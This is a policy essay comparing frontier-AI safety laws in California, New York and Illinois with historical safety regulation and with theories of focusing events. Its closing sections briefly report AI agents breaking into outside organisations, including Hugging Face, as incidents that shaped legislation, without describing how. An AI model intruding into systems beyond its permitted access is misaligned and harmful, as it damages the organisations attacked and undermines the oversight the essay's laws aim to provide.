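Since the veto, legal scholars have compared SB 1047 with the laws Congress passed to stop steamboats from blowing up. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 of the roughly 270 people on board died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Federal judges appointed local inspectors, who had to certify that a boat's hull was sound and its boilers were safe. The law did not define "safe", and it required "suitable" lifeboats without giving a number. Judges knew little about boilers, and the people who did often had money in the business, so the quality of inspection varied from place to place.

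In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival. It had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least 70 people died. Within five weeks Congress passed a much more detailed steamboat law. It restricted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with pressurized water, set the number of lifeboats, and required pilots and engineers to be licensed. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi. In 1871 Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service, which applied the same rules across the country.

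The scholars argue that a safety law needs specific standards and a central body to enforce them, and that SB 1047 repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving the details for later.

This account is broadly right, but the central body began to take shape earlier than it suggests. The 1852 law also created nine supervising inspectors, who each oversaw a region and met every year to agree on common rules. John Burke's 1966 history of these laws, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, treats the 1852 system as an early federal regulatory agency and credits it with saving many lives. The detailed standards and national supervision arrived together, so it is hard to say which did more good.

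The *Sultana* disaster is a weaker argument for a central service than it seems. A stricter inspector might have rejected the patched boiler. But army officers, some of whom had apparently taken bribes, loaded more than 2,000 people onto a boat meant for 376, and at the end of a war a civilian inspector would have had trouble stopping them.

Congress could also have written a specific law in 1838. The Treasury had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, and in 1836 the institute's scientists gave Congress their results and a draft law. Congress used little of it. But nobody has an equivalent of the water-pressure test for AI models, so detailed standards written now might resemble the Red Flag Act more than the law of 1852.

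This is a good argument for a body that can write rules and then change them. On that point, SB 1047 was mostly unlike the 1838 law, which let scattered inspectors decide what "safe" meant and gave nobody the job of making them agree. The bill left the details to one state agency with a deadline and a board of experts, which is closer to the 1852 arrangement.

The parallel fits SB 53 better, because each developer decides what risk is acceptable and nobody in the state government can write a common standard. SB 53 is weaker in one respect than the 1838 law, which required boats to be inspected.

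A central service does not guarantee good inspections, however. In May 1904 the Steamboat Inspection Service, then 33 years old, approved the life preservers and fire equipment on the *General Slocum*, a New York excursion steamer. Six weeks later the boat caught fire on the East River with more than 1,300 people aboard, many of them children on a church outing. The fire hoses burst, the old life preservers fell apart, and about a thousand people died.

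### The meatpackers and regulatory capture

The scholars' other main comparison is about regulatory capture. After Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* described the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants, people bought less meat. The biggest packers had resisted federal inspection, but they came to accept it as a way to win customers back.

The packers also got the bill changed before they accepted it. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted them to pay for inspection and to put dates on canned meat. The law Congress passed that June required neither, and taxpayers paid the inspectors. Small packers still had to meet the new sanitary rules, which large plants could more easily afford.

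The big packers' change of position was less sudden than it looks. Federal inspectors had worked in the large plants since the 1890s, because several European countries had banned American pork and exporters needed a government stamp to sell it there again. The 1906 law partly extended a system that the large firms already knew and found useful. It also protected the public better, by requiring inspectors to check animals before and after slaughter and to enforce cleanliness in the plants.

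Something similar happened in New York, on a smaller scale. Lawmakers dropped the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, and Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the result as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Its stated reason, that it prefers one set of rules to several, is legitimate. The packers, however, also gained a government stamp that helped them sell meat. Registration with DIGIT does not certify that a model is safe, although a company might still advertise it as if it did.

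The packers got taxpayers to fund their inspectors, but in New York large AI developers will pay for DIGIT. A legislature that pays for an agency can underfund it when the industry lobbies for cuts, while an agency funded by fees may hesitate to upset the companies that pay them. Fees are probably safer here because the act obliges the developers to pay and the state sets the amount. Unlike an auditor's client, which can switch auditors, a developer can't change regulators without leaving New York. If one did leave, the others would presumably have to pay more.

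The scholars also feared that AI companies might influence the Board of Frontier Models. Industry and open-source representatives would have held two of its nine seats, too few to control it alone. But the other experts might have had ties to the companies, since much of the field's expertise comes from a few firms. A ban on owning shares in a developer would not exclude experts who hope to work for one.

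But the meatpackers won their main concessions in Congress, before the new inspectors had started work. AI companies did the same in Sacramento and Albany, fighting the Division and the release ban while the bills were still moving. Refusing to create a regulator does not remove industry influence, because companies can still lobby the legislature whenever it considers a change.

Other industries have found partial defenses against regulatory capture. A regulator should not also promote its industry, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulatory role, stations inspectors at each plant, has them report to a regional office, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. New York could use inspectors this way, but it would first have to provide DIGIT with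 inspectors and a right to enter developers' premises.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act on the same day as the meat law. The drug act punished sellers of medicines for lying about the ingredients. But in a 1911 case about a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims that a medicine cured a disease. The next year Congress banned such claims, but prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud.

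This drug law resembles SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act much more closely than SB 1047, though scholars have compared its narrow scope with SB 1047's size thresholds. All three laws mainly require companies to tell the truth about a product, and they let a company sell a bad product if it does so. SB 1047 would not have allowed that. The new laws handle false statements better than the drug law did, because a company has to show that a false statement was reasonable as well as honest.

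### A regulator that came out of a crisis

DFS is partly a product of a disaster, the financial crisis of 2008. New York created it in October 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments, and Governor Andrew Cuomo cited the crisis in arguing for the merger. The crisis had exposed gaps between regulators. New York's insurance department, for example, supervised some of the insurer AIG's subsidiaries but not the division whose bets on mortgage debt brought the company down. Both departments were about 150 years old, so the crisis led the state to reorganize its financial regulators rather than create them.

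This history does not seem to have played a part in the debate over the RAISE Act. Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* quotes Hochul, Bores and Gounardes at the signing, and none of them mentions the crisis. State officials said putting the office in DFS would build on the agency's existing work, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). DWT notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

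That experience is useful for handling incident reports and protecting a model's weights from theft, but much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. Alston & Bird points out that DFS now regulates large AI developers even if they have nothing to do with finance, so its staff will have to learn a subject that bank examiners never needed. The department can check banks' capital ratios against a required minimum, but the RAISE Act gives it no such minimum for safety frameworks.

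## Can independent oversight be adopted without a disaster?

New York reorganized its financial regulators after a crisis, and Congress put auditors under supervision after Enron. National steamboat inspection began only after several boats had burned or exploded. Lawmakers in California and New York wanted to oversee frontier models before anything comparable had happened. Research on how governments make laws suggests that adopting oversight without a disaster is possible but harder.

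### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained reform as the meeting of three streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that experts and advocates have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the public mood. When someone joins the three, a policy window opens for a while. Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push" from what he called a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*.

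Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's coauthors, had given a stricter definition in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public at about the same time as officials. He said "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the debate. Interest groups then often fought to widen or contain the issue.

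In Kingdon's account, reform can happen without a disaster. An election can bring in new officials, or a worsening statistic can persuade the current ones, as long as somebody has a proposal ready. Birkland's account is less hopeful for people who want a new rule. Without a disaster, they never get a moment of widespread attention and have to rely on evidence that builds up slowly, as it does with many diseases. DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* examines nanotechnology, pandemic flu and global warming, three problems that caused concern because they might lead to a catastrophe. According to the book's subtitle, acting early "is so difficult".

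Disasters don't reliably bring reform either. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings get much attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy. They also cite research suggesting that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for reform. Bad experiences usually have to accumulate, and those of a neighboring jurisdiction can count too.

The main comparative study covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say that some crises change little and that some regulation arrives without a crisis. Because they chose cases where new rules had followed a crisis, they can describe how governments respond but not how often reform needs a crisis. They quote *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin's 2007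 study of the 1938 drug law, which said the link between crises and regulation remained "virtually unexamined".

### Two drug laws that followed deaths

By the 1930s almost everyone involved thought the 1906 drug act was obsolete. A replacement had been stuck in Congress since 1933, even though the Food and Drug Administration had exhibited dangerous but legal products in a display that a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors", according to the FDA's own history.

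In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. As Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company had broken no law by selling a poisonous drug without testing its safety. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

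President Roosevelt signed the new law the following June. The deaths sped its passage and also led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

Other drugs had hurt people over several years without prompting Congress to act. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, listed several, including dinitrophenol, which had killed some patients and blinded others. The elixir killed its victims within about two months, while newspapers and radio stations warned the whole country, so it comes close to Birkland's definition.

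The 1962 amendments began with a complaint about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and by his own later account his bill was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that had deformed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved it, but the company seeking approval had given more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors to try on patients. Congress passed the amendments that October.

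The new law required proof that a drug works, which was an odd response to thalidomide, since it did work as a sedative. Kefauver's proposals on prices would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and denied patents to modified drugs that were no real improvement. MDedge, a medical news site, notes that neither was adopted. The scandal helped pass the parts of his bill that seemed related to drug safety, but left the rest vulnerable to industry lobbying.

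So each disaster helped a proposal that already existed. In 1962 it hardly mattered that most of the victims were abroad. An AI disaster in another country might well have led California to act too.

### Oversight that came without a disaster

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In the 1960s critics began to say that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency (see the official history by Wellock and Boyle, 2025). No accident on the scale of the elixir had happened, and Three Mile Island was more than four years away.

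The reform did follow a different kind of crisis, though. Nixon had proposed the reorganization in June 1973, and the oil embargo that autumn gave Congress an urgent reason to want an agency for energy research. Supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since reformers attached an old proposal to a new problem. The reform was also easier than the one California attempted in 2024, because the government already employed people to license and regulate reactors and Congress mostly had to move them.

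The rules on genetic engineering are a clearer case of acting early. In 1974, when biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a committee of leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop the experiments that looked most dangerous. In February 1975, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, 134 scientists met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and 18 reporters. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already set up an advisory committee, which first met as soon as the conference ended. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, although nobody had been hurt.

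Scientists started the process because they were worried, and public alarm kept it going. The Asilomar conference had set off a wave of scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Time reported that people were asking whether biologists should police themselves, and one critic compared the biologists to arsonists running a fire brigade.

Asilomar's use as a precedent for independent oversight is open to criticism. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues that the meeting's real legacy was scientific self-regulation, which may win the public's trust without giving it much say. The government did not require outsiders on each institution's safety committee until 1978. Its guidelines applied only to federally funded research, so private companies could ignore them.

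Even so, NIH could stop paying a laboratory that broke the rules. The safety pledges AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 resemble Asilomar, but nobody could enforce them this way, because those who received the pledges were not paying for the research.

### The proposals that failed

Listing only successful reforms makes reform look easier than it is. Several other attempts to regulate gene splicing failed in the years after Asilomar, and they resemble SB 1047 more than the guidelines do.

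For a while the United States seemed likely to get a federal commission for biology modeled on the one for atomic energy. Kennedy sponsored the bill, but it died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen disliked each other. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) also recalls that New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill. Biologists lobbied hard against it, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a restriction on academic freedom. Researchers and investors worried about a "patchwork" of local rules, the same word opponents of state AI laws use today.

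Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than New York. At the city council's request, Harvard and MIT suspended the riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the subject. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, Time reported. Local politicians expected a federal law to follow, but none did.

| Proposal | Disaster beforehand? | Result |
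|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | More than 100 deaths | Proof of safety before sale |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Thousands of deformed babies, mostly abroad | Proof that a drug works; patent reforms dropped |
| Split of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | No, but an oil embargo | A separate nuclear regulator |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | No | Rules for federally funded research |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | No | Local rules slightly stricter than NIH's |
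| Kennedy's biology commission, 1977 | No | Died in a House committee |
| New York gene-splicing bill, 1977 | No | Vetoed |
| Acid Rain Program, 1990 | No | Binding limits on power plants' emissions |

Governments sometimes restrict private companies without waiting for people to die, although the table might suggest otherwise. Balleisen and colleagues give the Acid Rain Program as their example of reform without a crisis. Congress capped the sulfur that power plants could emit and required them to install monitors that report to the government. The damage to lakes had built up slowly, and the politics had changed, with a new president who had promised action and a new Senate leader from Maine, where acid rain fell. But the harm had already happened, and a monitor in a smokestack can measure its cause, while no equivalent monitor exists for a frontier model.

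The failure of the gene-splicing bills did no known harm. Later experiments suggested that gene splicing was safer than people had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. Carey's veto looks fairly good in hindsight, and arguments for early regulation that cite Asilomar should also take it into account. The evidence on AI has so far moved the other way, since the companies' own warnings have become more serious and their agents have broken into other organizations.

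### Explaining the veto of SB 1047

By September 2024 SB 1047 had a finished text, majorities in both houses and plenty of attention. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had probably served in part as a focusing event, because it was sudden and nearly everyone heard about it at once. The Los Angeles Times reported that Newsom told a conference the bill had "created its own weather system". Theories about how issues get attention can't explain much about his decision to veto it.

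Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 because there had been no victims, or because he didn't want to upset the largest developers. In the weeks before the veto, he signed 17 other AI bills, including limits on election deepfakes and a watermarking requirement (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Voters had seen deepfakes, but nobody had seen a frontier model help build a weapon. Those bills also required much less of the largest developers, so signing them is consistent with either explanation. A year later he signed SB 53, although there were still no victims on the scale that law describes.

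Public opinion doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Brice cites a YouGov poll from that September in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. They probably cared less than that figure suggests, since few voters follow state technology bills and their answers depend on how the pollster describes the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll that August and found more opponents than supporters. Neither poll is evidence that either decision would have hurt Newsom much politically. Birkland's account would lead one to expect such shallow support before a disaster.

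Companies had more to lose and lobbied hard. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The members had no vote in Sacramento, but they made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto the bill. In the statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published after the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry".

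Supporters of the bill lobbied too. More than 125 entertainers and executives signed a letter backing it, as did Elon Musk in a separate statement, though he called his support a "tough call" and his company xAI would have had to obey the bill. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the fate of such a bill could depend on how persuasive the last caller was. He may have been joking, and nobody has said who that caller was. If he meant it, the remark helps explain why companies that couldn't stop the bill in the legislature could stop it once it reached the governor.

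The flaws in SB 1047's first version explain why opposition formed better than they explain the veto. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, say the bill became a "lightning rod" partly because that version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open models. But the August 2024 amendments had dealt with most of the complaints about wording before the veto. Kohler and Klaus point out that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary injury law, so the final bill, which required the same, mostly spelled out an existing duty. Anthropic's position softened after the amendments, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Pelosi stayed opposed, and Newsom objected to the bill's basic design.

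Reliance on Washington is an even weaker explanation. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the subject, but Newsom rejected the view that California had no role and signed SB 53 when Congress had still not acted.

People also explained the veto by Newsom's political ambitions, since many expected him to run for president. But he could have pleased donors by vetoing the bill or voters by signing it, so the theory would have fitted either choice. It can't be tested without knowing whom he was trying to please.

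Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change SB 1047. A year later, the governor's office took part in the discussions that produced the final SB 53. That involvement and the bill's lighter duties are probably the best explanation in the public record for why Newsom signed it. His own advisers had shaped the law and the companies could accept it, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

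### Hochul's redline

New York gave a partial test of these explanations, because Hochul could rewrite a bill after the legislature had passed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported, citing unnamed people who had seen the document, that in December 2025 she sent the RAISE Act back with its text replaced by wording almost identical to SB 53. AI companies and startups had been urging changes to bring the act closer to SB 53. In the same week, Leading the Future, the political fund that wanted to defeat Alex Bores, began running ads in his district that said the act would "crush jobs".

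City & State reported that the governor at first treated her text as a best offer and the legislators refused it. She had more leverage because the bill would die if she did nothing by the end of the year, as Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The sponsors therefore had to choose between a weaker law and none. They won back the 72-hour deadline and the new office. They also got the law to require companies to describe how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, the wording in California's law. They lost the release ban and the training-cost test, which would have covered developers with huge investments and little revenue, including some in China.

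In 2024, OpenAI opposed state laws on the grounds that only Washington should regulate, and it asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. But when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also supported the result. OpenAI's objection to state regulation seems to have mattered less once the states asked for things it could accept.

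Company pressure would explain this well, but so would a simpler motive, the wish for consistent rules. Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, and a governor who cared only about consistency would also have copied SB 53. Federal hostility didn't stop her from signing on 19 December, soon after President Trump's order against state AI laws. She wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The order may even have made signing more attractive to a Democrat facing an election the next year.

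California's law showed New York that a large state could pass such a law without driving the companies away, the kind of neighbor's experience DeLeo and colleagues describe. It also gave the industry a text to demand, so California's compromise became the industry's opening offer in New York. Bores said the final act proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling", and the new office supports him on that point.

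### Illinois and the months after Hugging Face

Illinois adopted mandatory audits on 6 July 2026, less than a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that break-in can't have caused the law. Anthropic's three break-ins had begun in April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July, so they can't have caused it either unless someone told lawmakers about them privately.

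Earlier events might have contributed. Anthropic had reported a largely automated cyberattack in November 2025, and several companies had warned that their models were close to helping novices make biological weapons. Kingdon would class these warnings as slow indicators, and legislators had far more of them by 2026 than Newsom had in 2024. But lawmakers in California and New York had most of the same warnings when they accepted weaker laws, so rising capabilities can't be the whole explanation.

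Illinois also had two earlier state laws to copy, and it added one duty to them, with the first audits due in 2028. None of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, whereas Newsom wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois may therefore have worried less about companies leaving, though this is a guess about its motives. New York also has fewer of these companies than California, yet its governor still removed the strongest parts of the legislature's bill.

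The break-in comes close to being a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it revealed the possibility of worse, and officials and the public learned about it within days of each other. But its one victim was a company and nobody was injured, so there were no grieving families like those who wrote to Roosevelt in 1937. The limited responses so far are consistent with this. California's SB 813 and the White House accord both made audits voluntary, and AB 1405 concerned the registration of auditors. Legislators introduced the two California bills in 2025, before the attack, so it can at most have helped them advance.

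The order of events in one summer can't show that incidents produce weaker rules than calm does, and too little time has passed to tell. Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths and about seventeen to pass an oil pollution law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and in both cases a bill was already pending. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the attack. California's legislature had ended its session about seven weeks after the attack, and the recommendations the state published in November had not yet become a bill.

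These cases are also too few and too closely connected to show how much a disaster matters. New York copied California, and Illinois legislated after both, so they are closer to one experiment with variations than to three separate ones. At least one later event supports each explanation of the veto. The cases do show that states can adopt independent oversight without a disaster, because Illinois required outside audits and New York created an oversight office when no frontier model was known to have caused harm on the scale their laws describe.

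The drug laws suggest another reason to care which proposals legislators keep alive before a disaster. In 1938 and 1962 Congress had no time to start again, so under pressure it added to the bills it already had. If a frontier model causes a disaster, a legislature in a hurry will probably start from an existing text, such as the Illinois audit clause or SB 1047.
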